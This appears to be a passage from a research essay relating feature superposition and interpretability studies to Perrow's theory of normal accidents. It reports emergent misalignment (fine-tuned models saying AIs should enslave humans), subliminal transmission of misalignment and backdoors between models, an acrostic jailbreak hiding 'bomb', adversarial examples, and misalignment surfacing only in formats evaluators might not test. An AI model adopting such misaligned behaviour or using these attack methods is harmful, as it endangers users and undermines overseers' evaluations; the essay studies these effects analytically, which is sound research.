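A layer with two neurons produces two activations, which we can plot as a point in a plane. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others, or the network must do without it. The overlap matters when a later neuron checks whether a feature is present. The simplest check is a dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and a direction *f*ᵢ of length one, the result is

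*a*ᵢ + Σ *a*ⱼ (*f*ᵢ · *f*ⱼ), summed over every other feature *j*.

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from other active features. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so features at right angles do not interfere.

Training leaves some interference between features because the alternative is to lose features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two features have to fit into a single number. Each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. The network can store the first as +1 and the second as −1. The stored number is then correct unless both are present, when they cancel to 0, as if neither were there. This happens with probability *p*² and makes both features wrong, so the expected error is 2*p*². Dropping one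 feature gives an expected error of *p*. For features present one time in ten, the expected error is 0.02 if they share the number and 0.1 if one is dropped. For features present one time in a hundred, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Most properties of text are rare, and few sentences, for example, are in French or mention a dog.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in training. They had small networks compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

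### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon, the directions of five features, A to E, are 72 degrees apart in that order. Each feature is either present, with strength 1, or absent. A feature counts as detected if the dot product of its direction with the sum of the present features' directions exceeds 0.4. This fixed threshold is a simplification, since the network of Elhage and colleagues learned its own offsets. The directions of neighbouring features have a dot product of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and those of features two steps apart have a dot product of −0.81 (the cosine of 144 degrees).

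| Present | A | B | C | D | E | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | A |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | A and B |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | B |
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 1.62 | 0.50 | −1.31 | −1.31 | A, B and C |

When A is present alone, it leaks 0.31 to each of its neighbours, and the threshold removes the leak. When A and C are both present, each leaks 0.31 to B, which lies between them, so B reaches 0.62 and passes the threshold even though it is absent from the input. A and C also subtract 0.81 from each other, which leaves them with 0.19 each, and the threshold removes them too.

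Of the ten possible pairs, the five neighbouring pairs are detected correctly, but too strongly, and the other five all fail in this way. Adding B to A and C makes all three detectable again. If all five features are present, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input.

Failing pairs are rare when the features themselves are rare. If each feature is present one time in ten, as in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, a single feature turns up alone nine times as often as a failing pair does. If each is present one time in a hundred, it turns up alone 99 times as often. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls the leak from a single feature alternating interference and the collision of two features simultaneous interference. It adds that overlaps in small networks tend to be between features that rarely occur together rather than features that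 often do. Training therefore tends to remove common collisions and leave rare ones, much as engineers guard against likely faults but not against unlikely combinations of them.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but that an attacker can undo this protection by crafting inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never produce. Shi and colleagues describe a supporting test by Stevinson and colleagues on small artificial networks. When a network had as many dimensions as classes to tell apart, its directions settled at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

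### How far the pentagon resembles an accident

Perrow introduces his theory with a morning of household mishaps involving coffee, a loaned key, a bus and a generator. In the extracts that *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* reproduces, he says that the failures were "trivial in themselves", that each had a backup, and that they became serious when they interacted. The pentagon has the same pattern. A leak of 0.31 is trivial, and the threshold is a safeguard that fully handles one such leak but fails when two occur together. Nobody designed the angle between A and C, which matches Perrow's remark that such interactions were "not designed into the system by anybody".

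The pentagon can illustrate a complex interaction, but not a system accident in Perrow's strict sense, because nothing in it has failed. A and C are present, their directions are where training put them, and the threshold works as it should. This is more like the Mars Polar Lander, whose parts all met their requirements, than like Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck.

A less obvious difference is that the errors on pairs like A and C were part of the loss during training. The network ended up with a pentagon because those errors added less to the loss than dropping features would have. At Three Mile Island, nobody had considered that combination of faults. It is debatable whether a trade-off made by an optimisation procedure counts as a plan, but these collisions are at least not oversights in quite the way that the interactions Perrow describes are.

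### Superposition in large models

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". But in the last step of a language model, the directions for different tokens must overlap because there are more tokens than dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks* points out that Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a vector with 4,096 dimensions.

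The middle of the network is harder to study because nobody has a full list of its features. Shi and colleagues review a 2025 prediction by Liu and colleagues (not the team that studied relation neurons) that under strong superposition, a model's loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width, which means an exponent of 1. Open language models gave a close result, about 0.91, but the analysis treated tokens as the features and did not measure the middle layers.

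Direct tests for superposition can also mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that activations in transformers with random weights look sparse and interpretable too. It suggests that the input data may already be in superposition and that multiplying the data by any weight matrix preserves this. If so, finding many overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder does not show that training packed them together.

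Researchers also dispute whether networks compute with overlapping features or merely store them. Shi and colleagues trace this dispute through three studies of small networks. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple function to 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the target output had also mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the unmixed task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When the loss penalized large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve features. So training can produce overlapping computation, but whether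 it does depends on the loss, which engineers choose.

Overlap can also be useful. In the pentagon, neighbours strengthen each other, which helps when they often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that training on correlated features produces this arrangement, with related features in clusters, and that real language models contain similar clusters. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features overlap because the things they represent are related. In its example, features for a hand game overlap with one another, and so do features for a coin, but the two groups do not interfere. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a fairly small set of features that can be checked against human ratings, and also finds that language models use overlap to encode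 relations.

Only incidental interference resembles Perrow's unplanned interactions. Superposition certainly occurs at the output of large language models and probably occurs elsewhere. But these studies do not measure how much of the overlap is incidental, or how often a large model makes a mistake because two harmless features interfered with each other.

### Circuits for sums and for "I don't know"

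Researchers have also found useful interactions that nobody planned. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method gives a satisfying explanation of how the model handles only some prompts, so these circuits are examples and not a representative sample.

One circuit adds two-digit numbers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first worked it out in a companion paper. For 36 + 59, the model uses two paths in parallel. One works with rough sizes, and its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. No programmer wrote this method, and it differs from the one taught in schools, where you add the units and carry the 1.

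The same parts are also active in unexpected contexts. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, which probably nobody at Anthropic expected. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model gets the last digit of that year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded, which ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

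The other circuit is more important here because it can produce a false answer. Anthropic had fine-tuned the model to say when it does not know something. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks a question. Other features, which respond to familiar names and topics, suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, which suppresses the "can't answer" features, and it answers basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises and says it cannot find a record of him.

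The circuit goes wrong when the name is familiar but the answer is not. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the features that would have led to an apology. When the researchers inhibited the "known entity" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Activating such features for Michael Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport.

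The "known entity" features resemble the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. The features activate when a name is familiar, and the rest of the circuit responds as if the answer were available. Familiarity and an available answer usually go together. Anthropic planned for the model to admit ignorance, but there is no sign that anyone planned for a familiar name to suppress that admission.

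It is less clear that the features misfired. Karpathy is a known entity, so features with that label were arguably right to be active, and the fault lies in what their activity causes. The circuit also explains only part of the behavior. Activating the "unknown name" features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than natural activations.

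### Six rows of Perrow's table

These cases show that unplanned interactions exist, but not whether a transformer is likely to have many of them. Perrow's contrasts between complex and linear systems give some guidance, and six of these contrasts concern how the parts are arranged.

Perrow's example of *proximity* is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The tank and the engine had no functional connection, but they were close together. In a network, the physical position of a number in memory makes no difference, so closeness has to mean overlap between the directions that represent features. Unrelated features can be very close in this sense. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes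 how superposition also creates "interference weights", unwanted connections between features that exist only because the features share space. In the study, removing such connections from a toy network lowered its loss, so at least some of them were harmful.

*Common-mode connections* occur throughout a transformer. The residual stream, which all the layers share, is one, and the super weight is another. The arithmetic feature that helps with sums, observation times and citations is also one, because damage to it could affect all three.

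The residual stream also creates *interconnected subsystems*. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) removed ten attention heads that they had identified as GPT-2 Small's circuit for supplying a recipient's name, and the model also got worse at other tasks. They now score circuit-finding methods partly on how little of this damage they cause, which suggests that it is common. But the connections have structure. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sorted 1,536 learned features into 73 clusters by how strongly they interacted. Given descriptions of some features in a cluster, GPT-4o picked out another member from five candidates 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

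On *limited substitutions*, a transformer looks more like a linear system. Its parts can often stand in for one another, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do, although the super weight has no ready substitute. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses both a path through Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. As with the Hydra effect, however, substitutes can hide which parts matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the heads in GPT-2 by removing them, the primary heads scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When they stopped other heads from compensating, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

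Whether a transformer has *feedback loops* depends on what one counts as the system. A single forward pass has none, because layer 20 cannot change what layer 5 has already computed, and no position can take in information from a later one. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", are already active at the line break before the second line. This can look like feedback, because the word that will end the line seems to shape the words before it, but the influence runs forwards from the features at the line break.

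Text generation does have a loop, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words, with instructions to spell out the word and explain how to make one. The model spelled out the word, began to answer, and refused in the next sentence. It refused at once when asked directly. One plausible reading is that writing out the word let the model detect the harmful request that the prompt had hidden. The loop can also do harm, because a false statement early in an answer becomes part of the input for the rest.

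The evidence on *multiple and interacting controls* is mixed. Fine-tuning for one purpose often changes other things. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) attributes the loss of abilities during fine-tuning to feature interference. In its account, each row of weights handles several important features, so an update meant for one can disturb the others. *Spectral Superposition* similarly holds that changing one feature inevitably disturbs those that share its directions.

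Lindsey and colleagues report a good counterexample in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found separate features for the operation, the word and the language. They could swap "opposite" for "synonym", "small" for "hot", or one language for another without changing the rest of the computation, although swapping the operation took about six times the natural activation.

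Across the six rows, a text-generating transformer is more like a chemical plant than an assembly line, with substitution as the main exception. The rows describe conditions in which complex interactions are likely, but we can't work out from them how many there are.

### Evidence that only a few interactions matter

The best evidence against widespread complexity comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) choose ten words or phrases in a prompt and mask them in all 1,024 possible combinations. For each combination, they record how strongly the model favours a particular next token. They then explain these results as a sum of simple effects. An AND effect counts only if all the phrases in a given set are visible, and an OR effect counts if at least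 one of them is.

Ten phrases allow 2,048 such effects. On average, only about 10 to 79 of them were large enough to matter, depending on the model. The 100 strongest effects accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in outputs across all the masked versions. The same pattern appeared in image classifiers, in a network that recognises 3D shapes, and in language models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Larger models did not have noticeably denser interactions.

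Papers from 2023 to 2026 support this finding. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), earlier work from the group, reported 20 to 80 important effects per input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) closely matched language models' outputs using the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of effects. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found that a small set of strong interactions dominates language models' predictions and that large combinations seldom matter.

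*ProxySPEX* (2025), which uses a different mathematical method, finds that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that if a combination of several words has a strong effect, smaller combinations of the same words usually do too. In Perrow's pattern, parts that are harmless separately cause harm together, so studying the smaller combinations would not reveal the danger. If most strong interactions in language models can be anticipated from smaller ones, an engineer who has studied the simpler effects should be surprised less often.

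There is also some evidence of simplicity among the internal parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components and finds that those in the feed-forward layers tend to interact simply, even though the method did not select for simple interactions. But the study warns that its main measure of influence compresses any non-linear interaction into a single number. A circuit diagram that uses this measure may look more additive than the network is.

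A sparse set of effects can still consist mostly of interactions. Ten phrases have at most 20 single-phrase effects (ten AND and ten OR), so a model with 79 important effects must get most of them from combinations of phrases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues stress that the joint effect of several parts can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and that scores for single parts don't measure this difference.

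The main limitation of Zhang and colleagues' work for our purposes is that it concerns interactions between pieces of the input. One strong effect between two phrases may pass through thousands of internal features, and the count of interactions does not measure how those features affect one another. Ten phrases is also a small input compared with a prompt of many pages. The fitting procedure favours sparse explanations, though their close match with the outputs shows that it did not invent them.

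A model can also match 99.7 per cent of the variation and still be badly wrong about one unusual combination, and Perrow would expect trouble in such rare cases. The mathematical argument for sparsity has a similar gap, because it assumes that a network's average confidence rises steadily and smoothly as more of the input becomes visible. Zhang and colleagues find that this is true of most inputs, but the argument doesn't cover the rest.

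Their other results suggest that the unusual combinations are also less dependable. For pictures of people wearing glasses, the 100 most frequent effects covered 83 per cent of the important effects in a typical picture. For 3D models of motorbikes, the figure was 69 per cent. The rest varied more from case to case. In another experiment, they trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset. The classifiers shared over 70 per cent of the strength of single-piece effects, but only about 33 per cent of the strength of six-piece combinations. Larger combinations also grew stronger late in training, as the network began to overfit, or learn peculiarities of its training examples. Many of a network's more elaborate interactions may therefore be accidents of its data, which would make them hard to anticipate.

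Sparsity is compatible with Perrow's theory, in which only about 10 per cent of interactions are complex even in the most accident-prone systems. We cannot compare the 10 to 79 effects out of 2,048 with that figure, because Zhang and colleagues counted strong interactions, while Perrow estimated how many were unfamiliar or unexpected. We would need to know how many of the strong effects surprised the engineers who built the model, and none of these studies reports that.

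## Is unexpected behaviour evidence of unplanned interactions?

Studies that count a network's interactions do not record which ones were unexpected, so writers who call networks complex often cite surprising behaviour instead. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI systems have many properties of complex systems. Their evidence includes abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and models that produce insecure code and also give malicious advice on other subjects. They quote Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that it is "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". This definition is broader than Perrow's idea, because a model can meet it even if nobody can name an interaction inside the model that engineers failed to plan for.

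### Failed predictions and interactions

Unexpected behaviour shows that somebody's prediction was wrong. Two parts may have affected each other in a way nobody had considered, or people may have misjudged what a single part does or how widely a model would apply something it learned in training.

The usual test for an interaction is to change each part alone and then both together. Suppose that strengthening one feature raises a model's rate of harmful answers by 2 percentage points and strengthening another raises it by 3. On this measure, the features interact if strengthening both raises the rate by 40 points, but not if it raises the rate by 5, the sum of the separate effects. Whether the engineers expected the result does not affect the test.

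Perrow's definition concerns both how a system's parts interact and what people expect. Surprising behaviour is good evidence about people's expectations but weak evidence about the interactions. Everything a transformer does comes from interacting parts, including its most predictable answers, so that origin gives no reason to treat surprising behaviour as special evidence of how the parts interact.

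Emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and adversarial examples are three well-known surprises. To judge whether each is evidence of unplanned interactions, we need to know whether anyone foresaw it, whether several faults combined or one cause was enough, which internal parts were involved, and whether people understood it afterwards.

### Insecure code and malicious advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer in the data was only code, with a security hole that no comment pointed out. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to code,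 such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, say for a security class. So the effect depended on the combination of insecure code and an innocent request. This is a statistical interaction between elements of the training data, and we can't tell from it which parts of the trained network affect each other.

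According to Betley and colleagues, other groups soon found the effect in models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. But the rates vary greatly with the questions. A referee noted in the article's *Peer Review File* that on a second, preregistered set of questions, every model but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3 per cent of the time or less. The team then tested GPT-4.1 on these questions and found much higher rates.

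Almost nobody seems to have foreseen these findings. Betley and colleagues say they surprised even researchers in the field. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a summary of the research on the blog Intelligibberish, reports that AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments failed to predict the result.

One referee thought researchers should have expected this result. A 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues had shown that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so the referee argued that it "isn't surprising" if narrow training disables refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal is a separate matter, because their models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests but gave harmful advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful. Models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to stop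 refusing behaved differently. This answers the referee's specific claim, but the referee was right to suspect that a few directions might control a wide range of behaviour.

The same referee objected to the word "emergent", which in the study of complex systems describes properties that arise from many interacting parts. Betley and colleagues defended it with a definition common in machine learning, under which an ability is emergent if it appears in larger models but not in smaller ones. The effect's name is therefore not evidence about whether it arises from interactions between parts.

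### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder to split the activations in a middle layer of GPT-4o into 2.1 million features, then kept the 1,000 whose average activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice. To test whether a feature caused misalignment or merely accompanied it, they added its direction to the original model's activations and subtracted it from those of the misaligned models.

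Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm or satire.

Wang and colleagues suggest how narrow training could have such a broad effect. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening the features for that character lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data. But those features also affect the model's answers about marriage, money and politics. The team found further support when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers in one narrow area,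 and it also became broadly misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they infer that the training may draw on something the model already represents.

This explanation does not need several faults to coincide. The toxic persona feature is more like one of Perrow's common-mode connections, in which one part affects many others. Kolt and colleagues similarly use emergent misalignment to illustrate that safety failures may be correlated. But a system accident typically involves separate causes meeting in an unplanned way, not a common cause.

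OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) complicates this. It examines the features whose activity had fallen most. Many concern giving advice or answering questions, and the one that had fallen furthest seems to represent the model's usual assistant persona. Restoring that feature brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested, but suppressing such features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona drives misalignment while the assistant features protect against it.

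A harmful influence grew while a safeguard weakened, which sounds like Three Mile Island, where the relief valve stuck open while the emergency pumps' valves were closed. But the same fine-tuning caused both changes, whereas the faults at the plant had separate origins. It is also unclear whether the two changes interact in the sense of the test above. Both OpenAI studies changed one feature at a time. Testing for an interaction would require strengthening the toxic persona alone, suppressing the assistant persona alone, and doing both together. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how these features relate to behaviour, and that finding out how the features interact may require studying circuits. Different datasets also activated different mixtures of features, and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

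### Reversing and predicting emergent misalignment

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment was partly separable from the tendency to write insecure code. Few engineers would expect such a small change to fix a badly tangled system, though Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

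The team also found a possible early warning. In mixtures of good and bad data, misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5 per cent bad data, when the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. But the team knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably brought it out, and compared a model before and after a brief, narrow round of training. A developer looking for an unknown problem after months of varied training would have a much harder job.

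The effect seems partly predictable from the model itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. (They are not the Shanghai group that counted interactions.) They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. This fits Intelligibberish's report that the broadly misaligned solution reaches a lower loss than the narrow one.

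Emergent misalignment was unexpected, but within about four months researchers had a plausible explanation involving one cause and a small number of features. Engineers who fine-tune models can now look for emergent misalignment, so what was an unfamiliar sequence in Perrow's terms in 2025 is becoming familiar.

The effect of question format is better evidence of an interaction. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in Python code, even if the models had shown no misalignment on ordinary questions. Similarly, after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on number sequences it had written under instructions to be evil, its answers were more misaligned when the format of a question was closer to that of the training data. The effect of the changed weights therefore depends on how a question is laid out, and an evaluator who asks only ordinary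 questions could miss the misalignment.

### Owls in the numbers

Subliminal learning is stranger, because nothing appears to be wrong with the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and simple punctuation, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The team found similar shifts for other animals and for trees.

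Misalignment passes between models in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, used it as the teacher, and also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team kept only correct and harmless-looking ones, the rate was about 8 per cent.

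The trait passed reliably only between models with the same starting weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, could transmit preferences to each other, but most other pairs could not. A model that read the numbers in its prompt, without being trained on them, did not pick up the preference. These results suggest that the numbers contained no coded reference to owls, because other models should have been able to learn from one.

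Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of this. In a simplified version, the network has a single output, and *g* is the list of slopes of that output, one for each weight. The teacher starts from the same weights as the student and shifts them by a small amount *εv*. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about *ε*(*g* · *v*). To imitate the teacher, the student takes a gradient step proportional to this difference times *g*. The dot product of the student's step with the direction of the teacher's shift is therefore proportional to

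*ε*(*g* · *v*)(*g* · *v*) = *ε*(*g* · *v*)²

A square is never negative, so the student can move towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's shift, but not away from it. With two weights, slopes of (1, 2) and a teacher's shift in the direction (3, −1), the student steps along (1, 2). This moves the second weight the wrong way, but the dot product is 3 − 2 = 1, so the student gets closer overall. The argument doesn't depend on what the input is about. If the shift made the teacher favour owls, imitating the teacher on numbers will normally move the student towards owls too. If the two models start from different weights, those differences dominate and the argument fails.

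The team demonstrated the principle in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave it extra outputs that had no meaning and trained a teacher on the digits. A student with the same starting weights was then trained only to match the teacher's meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised digits with high accuracy, although its training included no digits or labels.

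Subliminal learning therefore has a cause that people can state in a few lines, and it involves no faulty part. The weights that produce numbers also help to produce opinions about animals, which is again a common-mode connection. But the theorem covers only one very small step, and it doesn't predict how large the effect will be or which traits will transmit. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences for many animals did not transmit at all in the open models they tested, and they could not explain why.

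### A name that switches on a preference

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at open models. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small adjustment to them. The adjustment's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee that a nudge will still be noticeable after many steps.

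The effect also depended on an apparently irrelevant sentence. By default, this model's software begins each conversation with an instruction stating that the model is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. The student that named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time had this instruction in both training and testing. When the team left it out of the test, the same student named the wolf only 12.9 per cent of the time. A student trained under a different instruction scored 13.0 per cent in that test, so the wolf training had almost no visible effect without the matching instruction.

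Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA adjustment on and off at different words. In students that had learned to prefer cats or eagles, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference, while switching it on everywhere except at "Qwen" nearly removed it. Most of the effect came from feed-forward steps in the early layers. These steps normally add facts about a name when the name appears, and fine-tuning seems to have stored the preference there, as if liking cats were a fact about Qwen.

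This is a much better example of an unplanned interaction than emergent misalignment is. The adjusted weights and the name each do little without the other. Nobody intended them to interact, and nobody could have seen the connection by reading the training data. Researchers partly understood it only after switching individual components on and off. Nief and colleagues still do not know why training on mismatched digits changes these particular weights. They also cannot tell whether the same thing happens in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

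They also call the effect fragile, which counts against treating it as common. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the instruction strengthened the wolf preference, up to 75.8 per cent, while using an instruction made of nonsense sentences almost eliminated it. Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning in their tests.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that student models copy their teachers at the level of individual activations rather than broader meanings, and calls the result a form of generalisation that is "hard to predict". *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites several other papers from the same year that propose mechanisms. *Beyond Owls* (2026) adds learned capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) to the list of things that can pass between models.

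The sequence most like an accident comes from Cloud and colleagues, who combined the two effects. A developer fine-tunes a model on code without noticing that the code has security holes, and the model becomes misaligned in ways that tests of its coding do not reveal. The developer later trains a successor on the model's mathematics solutions, after checking that they are correct and look harmless, and the successor is misaligned too. Each step seems reasonable, and the check on the data fails to stop the problem. But the unplanned interaction is between two training runs and that check, so it is evidence about how models are developed more than about the inside of any one network.

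### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are an earlier case of unexpected behaviour. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes later attacks that changed a single pixel and caused errors in classifiers that did well on ordinary test images.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an early explanation that involves no interaction between the pixels. Suppose that a neuron adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and that brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker makes each pixel 0.02 brighter if its weight is positive and 0.02 darker if it is negative. People would hardly see the difference. Each change raises the sum by only 0.0002, but together they raise it by 2, which may be enough to change the label. Each pixel has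 the same effect on the sum whatever the values of the others. People failed to predict the result because they underestimated how much many tiny changes add up to.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* summarises their argument that classifiers use "non-robust" features, patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the right label, even on images from other datasets. An attacker alters these patterns and leaves the visible ones alone. Classifiers trained to rely only on robust features are harder to fool but less accurate. On this view, no part of the network has failed. It learned real patterns in the images, and people were surprised because they had assumed it used the same features they do.

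More recent work gives interference between features a larger role. Gorton and Lewis claim in the title of a 2025 paper, cited by Nief and colleagues, that adversarial examples "are superposition", and the experiments on small networks described earlier also support this view. If interference is the main cause, adversarial examples are strong evidence of unplanned interactions.

Researchers know much more about how to construct these attacks than they did a decade ago, but they still disagree about why the attacks work. Both explanations may be partly right. Cloud and colleagues point out that non-robust features, unlike subliminal traits, carry over between unrelated models. This is easier to explain if the features are in the data than if the attack exploits accidental overlaps in one network, although networks trained on similar data might end up with similar overlaps.

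Perrow's theory concerns accidents, in which combinations come about by chance in a system that people are trying to run safely. An attacker instead searches for a combination that works. A successful attack shows that a harmful combination exists, but not how often it would occur if nobody were looking for it.

### Predictable averages and rare combinations

Some things about networks are highly predictable. Kolt and colleagues note that a language model's loss falls as a power law as developers increase its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. With computing power *C*, the rule is

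*L* = *aC*^(−*b*)

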